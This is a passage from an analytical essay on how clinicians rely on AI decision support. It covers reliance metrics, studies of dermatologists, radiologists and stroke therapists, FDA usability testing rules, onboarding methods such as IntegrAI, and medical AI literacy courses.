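Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the selective user from the one who copies the AI. Neither does accuracy on the disagreements alone, which researchers sometimes use as a measure of appropriate reliance. The agreement and switching figures do distinguish them, but don't show whether switching was the right decision. RAIR and RSR show this if researchers report both, since a user can score 100% on RAIR by always copying the AI, or on RSR by always ignoring it.

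The difference between these two users would matter if the system got worse. Suppose that after a faulty update the clinician and the AI are both right in 50 cases, only the clinician is right in 20, only the AI in 10 and neither in 20. If the selective user keeps the same RAIR and RSR, she gets 50 + 7 + 12 = 69 cases right, while the copier falls to 60.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies the same approach to advice from an LLM and adds a ratio, which is the rate at which people adopt right advice divided by the rate at which they give way to wrong advice. The selective user's ratio is 70% ÷ 40%, or 1.75. The copier's is 1, because she follows right and wrong advice equally often. The ratio is a convenient summary, but someone who almost never switches can get a high ratio from a handful of cases.

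Researchers haven't settled on one set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts 13 studies that measured over-reliance, eight that measured under-reliance, ten that used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine that used relative self-reliance (RSR). The choice of measure affects what counts as a failure. According to a comparison in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the traditional classification counts it as over-reliance when the user's first answer and the AI's advice are both wrong and the user's final answer is still wrong. RAIR and RSR leave this case out.

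Doses and probabilities need another measure, because a user can move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice expresses how far she moved:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

If a doctor first chooses a noradrenaline dose of 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, sees a suggestion of 0.30 and settles on 0.15, the weight she gave the advice is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25, because she moved a quarter of the way to the suggestion. A weight of 0 means she kept her first dose, and 1 means she fully adopted the suggestion.

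Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first choice toward the system's advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. It is the same whether the recommended dose was good or dangerous, so researchers have to report it separately for right and wrong advice. It is also undefined when the first choice already equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. An average of 0.5 could mean that every doctor moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the doctors adopted it fully and half ignored it.

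All the two-step measures could underestimate how much a system would influence someone who saw its output first, because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. This is a problem for tools like Vara's "normal" tag, which radiologists see before they open the images. For those tools, researchers can give the same cases to comparable groups with and without the AI and compare their error rates. RAIR and RSR also exclude cases where the AI agrees with a mistaken clinician, even though agreement might persuade her to cancel a test that would have revealed the mistake.

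### What 223 dermatologists did with the advice

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, used these measures with 223 dermatologists, who had 15 years' experience on average. Each dermatologist rated 24 sets of skin lesion images on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After rating each set, they saw a simulated AI's rating on a similar slider and could revise their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and made it wrong in five of the 24 cases, chosen at random.

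The dermatologists rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's advice. In 1,384 cases, they were wrong at first and the AI was right. They switched to the right answer in 139 of these, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 10%. In another 569 cases, they were right at first and the AI was wrong. They kept the right answer in 487 of these, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 86%. Based on the published counts, their accuracy was 63.9% before the advice and 64.9% after it, and it would have been 79% if they had followed the AI every time.

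Some of that gap comes from the scoring. Küper and colleagues counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong, so a dermatologist who was justifiably unsure was marked wrong. This never happened to the AI, because its ratings were always 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale. RAIR also doesn't measure partial movement toward the AI's rating. A dermatologist who rated a melanoma at 20, saw the AI's 83 and moved to 55 had gone more than halfway, but still counted as wrong. However, the average weight of advice was only about 0.1, so the dermatologists did change their ratings little.

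Küper and colleagues conclude that participants could to some extent tell right advice from wrong, because the weight of advice was slightly higher when the AI was right. The counts of changed answers don't support this very well. Dermatologists switched to the right answer in 10% of the cases where they were initially wrong and the AI was right, and to the wrong answer in 14% of the cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. The ratio described above would be about 0.7, which is worse than making no distinction. The cut-offs may also contribute to this, since someone who rates a malignant lesion at 65 only has to drop to 60 to become wrong, while someone who rates it at 20 has to go above 60 to become right.

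The researchers also tested what predicted reliance. Participants who trusted the AI more, according to a five-item questionnaire about the system they had just used, tended to have a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. The researchers report that trust explained 24% of the variation in RAIR and 21% in RSR. However, their test statistics imply about 6% and 4%, and the larger figures look like correlations misreported as shares of variation. Even in this study, where trust did predict reliance, a trust score would be little help in predicting how a particular dermatologist would behave.

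Küper and colleagues estimated how much each of the other traits affected reliance through its effect on trust. An effect of 0.01 equals one percentage point of RAIR or RSR.

| Predictor | Effect on RAIR | Effect on RSR | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency to trust technology, per point on a 5-point scale | +0.025 | −0.030 | Yes |
| Experience in dermatology, per year | −0.001 | +0.001 | Yes |
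| Liking for interacting with technology | +0.003 | −0.004 | No |
| Belief in one's own control over technology | +0.002 | −0.003 | No |
| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | −0.003 | +0.004 | No |

These effects are small: twenty more years of experience would be associated with a RAIR about two percentage points lower by this route. Confidence in the first answer, which the researchers inferred from how close the slider was to either end, did not change the relationship between trust and reliance. Confident dermatologists tended to keep correct answers more often, perhaps because they were more often confident when they were right. Dermatologists with up to five years' experience gained about as little from the AI as the others did.

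The researchers had planned to analyze all the traits in a single statistical model, but it fitted the data poorly, so they tested each trait separately. The participants were volunteers who judged images without a patient's history or any explanation from the AI. A dermatologist examining a patient in person might rely on the AI more, or have better reasons not to.

Choudhury and colleagues contrast the dermatologists' strong self-reliance with their participants' readiness to accept wrong advice, but the two studies used different denominators. The dermatologists' final answers were wrong in 625 of the 1,115 cases with wrong advice (56%), close to the 50% in the pilot. However, in 543 of those 625 cases the dermatologist was already wrong before seeing the AI's rating. The nurses in the pilot may well have been more easily led than the dermatologists, but the published figures aren't enough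 to establish this.

### How device makers test users

Medical device manufacturers have been testing users for longer, under the name of human factors or usability engineering. The aim is to find the mistakes people make with a device and redesign it until the dangerous ones are rare or impossible. The process starts with a use-related risk analysis, a table that lists each task a user has to do with the device, what could go wrong, how much harm would follow and what the manufacturer has done to prevent it. The FDA advises manufacturers to give more weight to the severity of harm than to its probability, because it is hard to predict how often people will make a particular mistake.

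A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. FDA counts compromised medical care as harm, so interpreting an AI system's output can be a critical task. With an AI system that reads mammograms, one such task might be deciding whether an examination tagged "normal" needs further assessment. A radiologist who makes the wrong decision could miss a visible cancer and delay the diagnosis. To test for this error, evaluators can give radiologists an examination that shows a cancer but is tagged "normal".

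Formative tests take place while the design can still change. Users can think aloud as they work, and testers can interrupt to ask what confused them. The summative test, which FDA calls human factors validation, uses the final design. It covers every critical task under realistic conditions and gives participants roughly the training that real users would get. Testers mustn't ask participants to think aloud, because people don't normally do so at work, but they interview participants afterwards about every error and close call. If the test exposes a serious problem, FDA does not accept a manufacturer's promise of "additional training" without data showing that the training would work.

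FDA's 2016 guidance sets a general minimum of 15 participants for each user group. Doctors and patients who use the same device are separate groups, so a symptom checker meant for both would need at least 30 people. FDA issued a revised version, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), in August. The human-factors firm Research Collective lists the changes as updated definitions, a shorter section on documentation and the removal of a report template. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the expectations for validation testing as essentially unchanged. IEC 62366-1, the international standard for the same process, sets no minimum number of participants, and regulators outside the United States who work from it generally don't either.

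Under separate FDA guidance in force since August 2026, only some manufacturers have to send the agency new test results. The requirement depends on whether there are critical tasks and, as Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, on the history and complexity of the user interface and the adequacy of existing safeguards. In a public briefing, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials gave the example of an update that improves how well AI software detects lesions in the gut but leaves the interface unchanged. For that update, the manufacturer need only submit a conclusion and a short summary.

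That makes sense if the danger is a confusing screen. It makes less sense for users' mental models, because an update can change which lesions the software misses while every button stays where it was. A doctor who had learned the old weaknesses would then check the wrong cases. (A change to the training or labelling would take the update out of this lightest category, and FDA stresses that the categories only govern what manufacturers submit. They should still do whatever testing the risks call for.)

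These tests mostly happen in simulation. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers the first studies of AI decision support with real patients. It lists what researchers should report, including how often users agreed with the system, when and why they departed from its recommendations, whether it changed their minds, how usable it was, and how their performance changed as they learned to use it. A study can follow the guideline fully and still find that people use the system badly.

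### What 15 users can establish

The FDA's figure of 15 participants comes from a 2003 experiment by Laura Faulkner, who had 60 people use the same software and then looked at smaller samples of the group. Samples of 15 people found 97% of the known problems on average, and even the worst found 90%. Samples of five averaged 86%, but the worst found only 55%.

A test with 15 participants has about a 79% chance of revealing, at least once, a problem that affects 10% of users. The chance that all 15 participants avoid the problem is 0.9^15, or about 21%. For a problem that affects 1% of users, the chance of revealing it is only 14%.

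If none of 15 users fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% (the one-sided 95% upper bound), because at that rate a group of 15 would have no failures about 5% of the time. A hospital would need 59 users with no failures to rule out a rate above 5%, and 299 to rule out a rate above 1%.

A test with 15 people is enough to find most serious flaws in a design, which is what FDA wants from it, but it is too small to show that a serious mistake is rare. Relying on wrong advice also differs from a design flaw such as a badly labelled button. Almost everyone will do it sometimes, so a hospital needs to know how often.

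Giving each person more cases helps, but RSR counts only cases in which the AI is wrong and the person was right at first. In the dermatology study, on average only about 2.6 of each participant's 24 cases met this condition. Fifteen such participants would supply about 38 cases. With an RSR of 86%, the margin of error would be at least 11 percentage points either way, and wider in practice because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

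Scores for individuals are much less precise. With two or three relevant cases, a dermatologist's RSR can only be 0%, 33%, 50%, 67% or 100%. Even if a test had ten relevant cases and she kept her own answer in eight, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A hospital could use a test of this length to compare two versions of a course, but it shouldn't use it to decide which doctors may use the software.

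A test of reliance needs enough AI errors to show whether users catch them. If the AI is wrong as rarely as the real system, each participant may need to review hundreds of cases. Adding errors shortens the test, but if the AI is wrong half the time, sensible users stop believing it, and the test measures how they treat a bad system. A reasonable compromise is to keep the error rate fairly realistic, choose cases that most clinicians get right unaided, and pool the results across a department.

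### What score is good enough

Nobody seems to have justified a pass mark for understanding a clinical AI system, so a hospital that requires 80% on a quiz has usually chosen that number arbitrarily. Küper and colleagues treat higher RAIR and RSR as better, but neither they nor Choudhury and colleagues set a threshold. FDA recommends that manufacturers define success on each task before the test, but it says that the purpose of validation is not to meet "numerical acceptance criteria". It wants manufacturers to investigate each serious error and find its cause.

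An overall percentage is a poor standard because the questions don't matter equally. Every user could score 90% and still miss the one question about patients for whom the system is unsafe. A better standard would list the few facts where a user's mistake could lead to serious harm, and require every user to get all of them right. This follows the logic of critical tasks and doesn't need a theory of how much total knowledge is enough.

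A hospital could work out a minimum standard for reliance from the consequences of right and wrong answers. In the example of 100 cases, the selective user gains 14 right answers from the AI and loses 4, while the copier gains 20 and loses 10. Both end up with 10 more right answers than they would have without the AI. But suppose that each gain spares a patient an unnecessary biopsy, each loss is a missed melanoma, and the hospital considers a missed melanoma three times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The selective user then has a net benefit of 14 − 12 = 2, but the copier has a net loss of 10 (20 − 30 = −10), so her patients would be better off if she had no AI.

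More generally, the AI helps a user as long as:

RAIR × (cases where only the AI is right) > harm ratio × (1 − RSR) × (cases where only the user is right)

With these numbers, a user whose RAIR is 70% needs an RSR above 53% to break even. A hospital would presumably want to do better than that. It would also have to defend the ratio of three, a judgement about harm that patients might reasonably want a say in, and repeat the calculation for each system and each group of users. But people could then argue about the assumptions, which they can't do with an unexplained 80%.

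## Teaching users where a particular system succeeds and fails

Onboarding teaches people about one system before they use it. It covers many of the same facts as a label, but mostly through example patients. The user assesses a few of them, compares her answers with the system's, and learns when to rely on it. For example, the sepsis model's label might include a warning that it misses most sepsis in young patients. During onboarding, a doctor would see a feverish 25-year-old for whom the model gave no alert, and be asked what she would do next.

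Example cases may also influence users for longer than accuracy figures do. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) cites an experiment in which a system's stated accuracy affected how much people trusted it, but the effect faded quickly once they saw the system at work. Users will form an opinion from the first cases they see anyway, so it is worth choosing those cases carefully.

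### Choosing the cases

Demonstrating a system on cases it gets right is probably a bad way to start, though vendors have every reason to do it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

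No group saw errors early on, so the experiment can't establish that the ten good cases caused the radiologists to defer. But it shows how far people can follow a system that has always been right so far, and a session showing only successes would put new users in much the same position.

Examples of false alarms are especially useful for teaching novices. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI, compared with 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.

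The false alarms pictured in that study include a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off and an artery that divides and rejoins. Both are normal variants that a teacher can name and show. A trainee who has seen them can question a particular kind of mark, which is more useful than vaguely distrusting the software. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, a 2025 study, also recommends teaching young pathologists early about AI's limits, because they are the most vulnerable to over-reliance.

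Misses are harder to teach, since nothing on the screen draws attention to them. The user has to find the abnormality herself, and then notice that the system did not. For the sepsis model, a short session could use these four invented patients, with the figures from the Boston study:

| Patient | Model's output | What the doctor should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 80, pneumonia and falling blood pressure, has sepsis | Alert | The model catches about two-thirds of cases in patients over 69 |
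| Aged 82, recovering from a hip operation, no sepsis | Alert | It also flags about a third of older patients without sepsis |
| Aged 25, fever and fast pulse, has sepsis | No alert | It misses about two-thirds of cases in patients under 34 |
| Aged 27, broken leg, no sepsis | No alert | It flags fewer than 1% of young patients without sepsis, so an alert for a young patient is unusual |

The model is wrong about two of these four patients, so a doctor who saw the cases without the right-hand column could easily conclude that it is wrong half the time. Strong and colleagues found that errors can make clinicians' trust collapse. However, people tend to tolerate faults they already know about, so showing failures is reasonable as long as the teacher also says how often they happen.

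Some hospitals may prefer to let clinicians try out a system freely. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* describes clinicians who explored patient scenarios this way. They first got to know the screen, then worked out how the model operated, then considered its risks, and finally decided when they would rely on it. The study suggests that their positive attitude at the start probably made them more willing to rely on it. If failures are rare, however, a clinician exploring freely could try 20 patients and never see one. Free exploration would probably work better after clinicians have worked through a set of chosen cases.

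### Prediction, feedback and a rule

In the teaching method that Mozannar and colleagues proposed in 2021, the user answers each example herself, as she would at work. She then learns whether she was right and whether the AI was. Next, she sees what similar cases have in common and writes down when to trust the AI in such cases.

The learner should give her own answer before she learns the correct one, because an error looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. Her answer also gives her something to compare with the system's output, which the pathologists in the prostate study lacked. A teacher can also test her mental model of the system by asking her to predict its output.

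Feedback on a single case can mislead users. Suppose the system is right about 90% of scans of a certain kind, and the example comes from the other 10%. A user who is told only that the system was wrong will learn to ignore it on a kind of scan it usually gets right. The teacher needs to pick a typical example, or at least say how typical it is.

The user then needs a rule for new patients that refers to something she can see before she knows the answer. In one of the experiments below, people had to say whether a blurred photograph contained a traffic light. They read on an introductory card that the AI was right on 86% of images without traffic lights. They could not use that figure directly, because they did not know which images had traffic lights. "The model misses most sepsis in patients under 34" is a better rule, because the doctor knows the patient's age from the start. For patients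 under 34, she can give little weight to the absence of an alert.

The 2021 method also uses contrasting examples to show where a rule stops applying. For the sepsis model, a teacher might present a 50-year-old patient after the 25-year-old. Otherwise, doctors may apply what they learned about young patients to everyone.

### Two tutorials for radiologists

In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) tested two onboarding tutorials on 20 doctors from seven Dutch hospitals. Sixteen were radiologists, one was a nuclear radiologist and three were trainees. The doctors looked for nodules (small growths in the lung) on CT scans of the heart, estimated the probability of cancer and recommended follow-up. The AI system marked nodules, classed each one as benign or malignant, and displayed its confidence level.

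Both tutorials explained the system's abilities and common mistakes step by step, using three scans with obvious cancers, false alarms and missed nodules. The informative tutorial presented only this material, while the reflective one also asked four questions about the system and gave feedback on the answers. The researchers then split each tutorial group in half. One half saw only the AI's findings (the "black box" condition), and the other also saw a list of each nodule's features, such as its size and margins. This produced four groups of five doctors.

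Each doctor then assessed seven more scans, first alone and then with the AI's findings. The researchers tested the doctors' knowledge of the system with 11 questions and measured trust with 12 statements. They did both before the tutorial, after it and at the end.

The average knowledge score rose from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "I do not know", so someone who guessed "yes" or "no" every time would average 5.5. Scores improved significantly with both tutorials, with no significant difference between them. Scores did not change significantly over the next seven scans, so doctors probably don't pick up this knowledge just by using a system for a short time.

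Trust did not change significantly overall, but it fell over the seven scans among the ten doctors who saw the nodule features, and not among the others. Some doctors had noticed that nodules with similar features received different predictions. They didn't know that two expert radiologists, rather than the AI, had written the features by hand. The fall in trust was therefore partly a reaction to explanations that had no real connection to the predictions. Ewals and colleagues add that lower trust might be appropriate, since the model itself might be inconsistent.

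The doctors made limited use of the AI's advice, as these counts from the 140 assessments show:

| Part of the assessment | Answers changed | Usual direction | Confidence changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodules | 27 | More nodules (23) | 82, of which 75 rose |
| Probability of cancer | 32 | Higher (24) | 50, of which 42 rose |
| Follow-up advice | 12 | Earlier follow-up (8) | 28, of which 22 rose |

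The advice on follow-up matters most to the patient. The doctors' advice matched the guidelines in 94 assessments before they saw the AI's findings and in 100 afterwards. They corrected seven wrong recommendations and changed one right recommendation to a wrong one. Their confidence rose much more often than their answers improved. Every patient had cancer, so greater caution was almost certain to look like an improvement. With ordinary patients, that caution might mostly have led to more scans for people with harmless nodules.

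Neither the type of tutorial nor the list of features made a significant difference to how often doctors changed their assessments. The two tutorials had taught about equally well, so there was little reason to expect them to affect behaviour differently. The study had no group without a tutorial, so it cannot show whether being taught changed the doctors' behaviour, or how much of the rise in scores came from answering the questionnaire a second time.

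The sample was too small to detect anything but large effects. With ten doctors per tutorial and scores this variable, the reflective version would have had to beat the informative one by about 2.5 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the entire gain was only 2.9 points. The 140 assessments were also not independent, because each doctor contributed seven. Differences between doctors accounted for about 20% of the variation in whether they changed their cancer estimates, so for comparing groups on that measure, the assessments were equivalent to roughly 64 independent ones, fewer than the 124 the researchers had calculated they needed.

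Counting how often radiologists changed their assessments is a poor test of whether teaching worked. Even the system's high-confidence predictions that a nodule was malignant were right only 38% of the time, so a radiologist who understood this would have good reason to leave some of her assessments unchanged. (Participants said they found such percentages hard to interpret.) Relative AI reliance (how often people who are initially wrong switch to correct AI advice) and relative self-reliance (how often people who are initially right keep their answer when the AI is wrong) would better measure whether onboarding improved decisions.

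I therefore think the evidence suggests that a tutorial with three scans can teach radiologists facts about a system, but its effect on their decisions is unknown.

### Letting data choose the lessons

An expert radiologist chose the scans for the Dutch tutorials. This works if the expert knows where users go wrong, but she may not. Mozannar and colleagues have tried to use data about users' decisions to work out what to teach.

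Their 2021 method assumes that when a user meets a new case, she remembers similar examples from her training and does what worked there. If none is similar enough, she falls back on her old habits. With this assumption, an algorithm can predict how many errors she would make after seeing a given set of examples. It builds the set one example at a time, each time adding the one that should prevent the most errors.

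The researchers tested the method on online workers who answered questions about written passages with an AI's help. They had simulated the AI, so they knew where it was weak. Only about half of the participants described these weak areas correctly, and those who did performed better on the task. Careful people may be better at both identifying the weak areas and answering the questions, so this comparison doesn't prove that knowing the weak areas helped. But if half of users draw the wrong lesson from well-chosen examples, it seems unwise to leave them to work out an AI's weaknesses alone.

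Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore automated the writing of the rules. Their method, IntegrAI, has five steps:

1. People do the task alone and with the AI, without any lessons. The researchers record their answers and whether they used the AI's.
2. Software converts each case into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers.
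3. An algorithm looks for regions, which are groups of similar cases where people would make fewer errors if they always followed the AI, or always ignored it. It looks for regions of a reasonable size in which most cases call for the same action.
4. An LLM describes each region in words, based on 15 cases from inside it and five from outside. The algorithm then finds the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, and the LLM revises the description to account for them.
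5. Users learn one region at a time. They answer an example with the AI's output in view, find out who was right, and read the rule. They also see how well people and the AI do in that region, and can browse other cases from it. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The fourth step is needed because a first description is often too broad. One region in the researchers' example contained night photographs of highways without cars. The LLM's first description left out the absence of cars, because the captions only mentioned cars that were present. The algorithm then found a photograph of a busy city street at night that resembled the description but lay outside the region. Given this and other counterexamples, the LLM added that the highway was uncongested.

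To choose regions in the third step, the algorithm calculates how much each rule would help:

gain = sum over the region's cases of (loss under the user's present habit − loss under the rule)

The loss measures how bad a wrong answer is. In the simplest version, each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0. Suppose a region has 40 cases. Users currently ignore the AI there and make 14 errors, but they would make 6 if they followed it. The gain from the rule "follow the AI" is 14 − 6 = 8. Users should also know that they would still make 6 errors if they followed the rule.

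In medicine, different kinds of error would need different weights. Suppose the 14 errors under the present habit are 12 false alarms and 2 missed cancers, and the 6 under the rule are 1 false alarm and 5 missed cancers. If a missed cancer counts as much as five false alarms, the weighted total is 12 + 10 = 22 for the habit and 1 + 25 = 26 for the rule. The gain from the rule is then −4, so it is not worth teaching even though it would have prevented eight errors.

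### Testing the automated lessons

The researchers tried IntegrAI on two non-medical tasks. Online workers either looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs or answered multiple-choice questions from various academic subjects with the help of GPT-3.5, an older LLM. All first saw a card with basic facts about the AI. Some then took the lessons, and some saw recommendations during the test about whether to use the AI's answer when a case fell in one of the regions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

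| Condition | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| After IntegrAI lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After simpler lessons | 80.4% | Not tested |
| After IntegrAI lessons, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the traffic light task, people who took the lessons were 5.4 percentage points more accurate than those who used the AI without them (the paper also gives this gain as 5.2%). This difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The lessons did not slow people down.

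Mozannar and colleagues suggest that this improvement came from insight into the regions, because simpler lessons produced no significant gain. Those lessons used regions from another algorithm and gave people practice and feedback but no written rules. But the gap between the two lessons was only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so it could easily be chance, and practice with feedback may account for much of the benefit.

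The lessons had no detectable effect on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers point out that the AI was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so following it was usually right. GPT-3.5 also gave a short explanation with each answer, which often included expressions of uncertainty, so users could spot some doubtful answers without having learned any rules.

The evidence that recommendations alone do harm is weaker than MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* suggests. The article reports that people who saw only the recommendations performed worse, and quotes Mozannar's explanation that they seemed confused and that people dislike being told what to do. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored 5.2 points lower than people with the AI alone and took about six seconds longer per question, but the drop in accuracy was not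 statistically significant after correction (p = 0.10). On traffic lights, they scored about four points higher, which was not significant either.

David Sontag, the senior researcher, told MIT News that doctors might one day have to do similar training before they use AI for treatment decisions. Hospitals would first need a lot of data. Finding 40 examples from a region that contains 2% of cases takes about 2,000 cases, and clinicians would have to judge many of them both with and without the AI. A rare but dangerous kind of miss might never form a region big enough for the algorithm to find, so experts would still have to add some lessons by hand.

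IntegrAI's rules also offer only two choices, using the AI's answer or ignoring it. The researchers left a third option, working with the AI to reach an answer, for future research. Clinicians often have better choices, such as repeating a blood test or asking a colleague. The best rule for a doubtful region may be to check these cases, and the gain formula would then have to include the time and money spent on checking.

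The right rule also depends on the user. For the same kind of scan, a novice might do best to follow the AI while an expert should trust her own reading. Lessons based on a department's average errors could therefore make its best clinicians worse. The researchers suggest tailoring lessons to the individual, but they have not tested this.

### Onboarding for stroke therapists

Two studies from Singapore tested onboarding with health professionals, both using a system that assesses stroke patients' arm exercises. It checks, for example, whether a patient can raise a cup fully to the mouth and whether she leans to one side to make up for a weak arm.

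For *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* (XAI means explainable AI), Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals, most of them stroke therapists, and four students. During each interview, they presented a tutorial on the system's purpose, training data and performance, and on three ways of explaining its outputs. After the part on how the system worked, they asked participants to predict three of its outputs for a new patient.

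Three of the 16 participants got all three predictions right, nine got two, two got one and two got none, for a total of 29 correct predictions out of 48. The tutorial presented each output as a choice between two answers, so guessing would give about 24 correct predictions, and the difference could be due to luck. Participants said they followed the general idea, but it is doubtful that many could predict the system's outputs. Those with more experience of technology did no better.

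Most participants struggled to say how accurate the system should be, though some suggested figures between 80% and 90%. They wanted a benchmark, such as how often two therapists agree about the same patient. One said that 70–80% might be enough if therapists made the final assessment, but that a system working alone should reach at least 95%. Participants also asked for a trial period, since they come to trust new colleagues by working with them. A trial would let them see the system's mistakes, but only if someone told them which outputs were wrong.

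Participants rated similar past cases as the most useful kind of explanation for onboarding. In a second study, *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024) gave this kind of explanation to 16 therapists. For each new patient, the therapist could look up similar cases from the training data and see how well the AI had done on them and how far human therapists had agreed. In the comparison condition, the therapist saw only the movement features that had most influenced the AI's output. Every therapist used both versions, with eight patients each. The AI was wrong about four of the eight.

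When the AI was wrong, the therapists' performance score fell by 7 points with the examples and by 11 without them. When the AI was right, it rose by 1 point with the examples and by 4 without. Overall, the AI lowered scores slightly in both conditions, which isn't surprising when half of its outputs were wrong. The examples may have made therapists less inclined to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

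The researchers conclude that the examples improved reliance, but their other figures give this little support. The share of right decisions was 89.6% with the examples and 88.9% without, a difference of about one decision in 140. Their discussion section reports a difference of 2.7 points, which doesn't match the results. The therapists' scores also differed before they saw any AI output, at 86 in the condition with examples and 81 in the one without.

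The examples appeared beside the patient whom the therapist was assessing, so the study tested something closer to explanation during use than to onboarding. In onboarding, therapists would see the examples beforehand and have to remember the lesson without them.

### The missing clinical trials

None of these experiments measured patient outcomes after clinicians completed onboarding. Searches of PubMed and arXiv in late 2026, including some limited to work from 2025 onwards, found no clinical trial of onboarding for a particular AI system. The searches were not exhaustive, so a trial may exist, but hospitals don't have a body of trial evidence to draw on.

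Interviews give some idea of how hospitals introduce these systems. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, one doctor remembered a briefing that described the system's sensitivity as "quite high". She said this reassured her that X-rays the AI reported as normal probably were normal. High sensitivity alone doesn't guarantee this or show which abnormalities the system tends to miss.

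Other doctors in the study gained confidence when the AI agreed with their own reading or the radiologist's report. A radiologist's report is a reasonable check, but agreement with the doctor's own reading is a weak one, because the doctor and the AI can miss the same thing. An onboarding session can avoid this problem by using cases with a confirmed diagnosis.

A useful trial would randomly assign clinicians to an onboarding session, a written summary, or the same amount of practice on ordinary cases with feedback. The practice group matters because IntegrAI's lessons were not clearly better than simpler ones. Some weeks later, all three groups would assess new cases, and the researchers would score separately how they handled right advice and how they handled wrong advice. A hospital network that introduces a system one site at a time could run such a trial fairly cheaply by randomly assigning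 each site a kind of teaching.

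## General courses in AI for clinicians

Teaching clinicians about each system separately is impractical when they use many. On one shift, a doctor might use a sepsis score, a tool that reads chest X-rays and an LLM that summarises letters, and an update could change any of them. Medical schools, hospitals and lawmakers have therefore turned to general courses in AI, often called AI literacy courses. These explain how AI systems work and how they typically go wrong, and teach people to question an LLM and check its answers.

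### What the courses teach

Stanford has taught AI to all its medical and physician assistant students since autumn 2025, according to Stanford Medicine's *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. In the WBUR radio interview *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI*, the medical school's dean says students start with how LLMs work, how developers train them and how they differ from an internet search. *Stanford AI Medical Education Curriculum and Teaching Resources* (Zahedivash and Ravi, 2026) provides materials that other schools can adapt, on topics that include prompting (wording requests to get useful answers), clinical reasoning with AI, data security, and legal and ethical questions. Stanford Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) requires students to verify any AI-generated content they submit and makes them responsible for any errors in it.

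Most American schools had done much less when Stanford made this change. WBUR cites a study that found that only 14% of them had a generative AI curriculum in 2024. WashU Medicine in St Louis has since added a class on the principles of AI for all students. Digital Health Insights' *At Miami’s Miller School of Medicine, AI curriculum begins with art* (2025) describes how first-year students at the University of Miami interpret works of art and then compare their readings with an AI system's. The exercise may teach students to value human judgement, but it probably won't help them recognise a false alarm on a scan.

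Courses for qualified staff vary just as much. Stanford University IT's *AI in Medical Education* is an eight-hour, $1,500 course for medical educators and clinical faculty. Doctors received at least 10 hours of training in one of the two Pakistani trials described below and 20 in the other. McGrath, Kim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 articles on medical AI education and found it fragmented, skewed towards certain specialties and rarely continued over time. They consider this a particular problem for generalist physicians, who arguably need general teaching the most because they see the widest range of patients.

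Some large American health systems combine general teaching with training on particular tools. TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support* describes "prompt-a-thons" at NYU Langone Health in New York, where clinicians try new models on blinded patient data. When a tool is for one unit or specialty, NYU Langone trains only the clinicians who will use it, and explains how it works and why the hospital is introducing it. Mayo Clinic sends staff a monthly newsletter and has found minute-long videos by colleagues useful for explaining small updates.

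Mayo checks how many clinicians have adopted a tool after 90 days, partly by counting repeat use, and plans further training if support requests show a common difficulty. This is a reasonable way to find out whether people can operate the software. But adoption figures can't show whether training helped anyone catch errors, because a clinician who accepts every recommendation would also count as a regular user.

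### The duty to teach staff in the European Union

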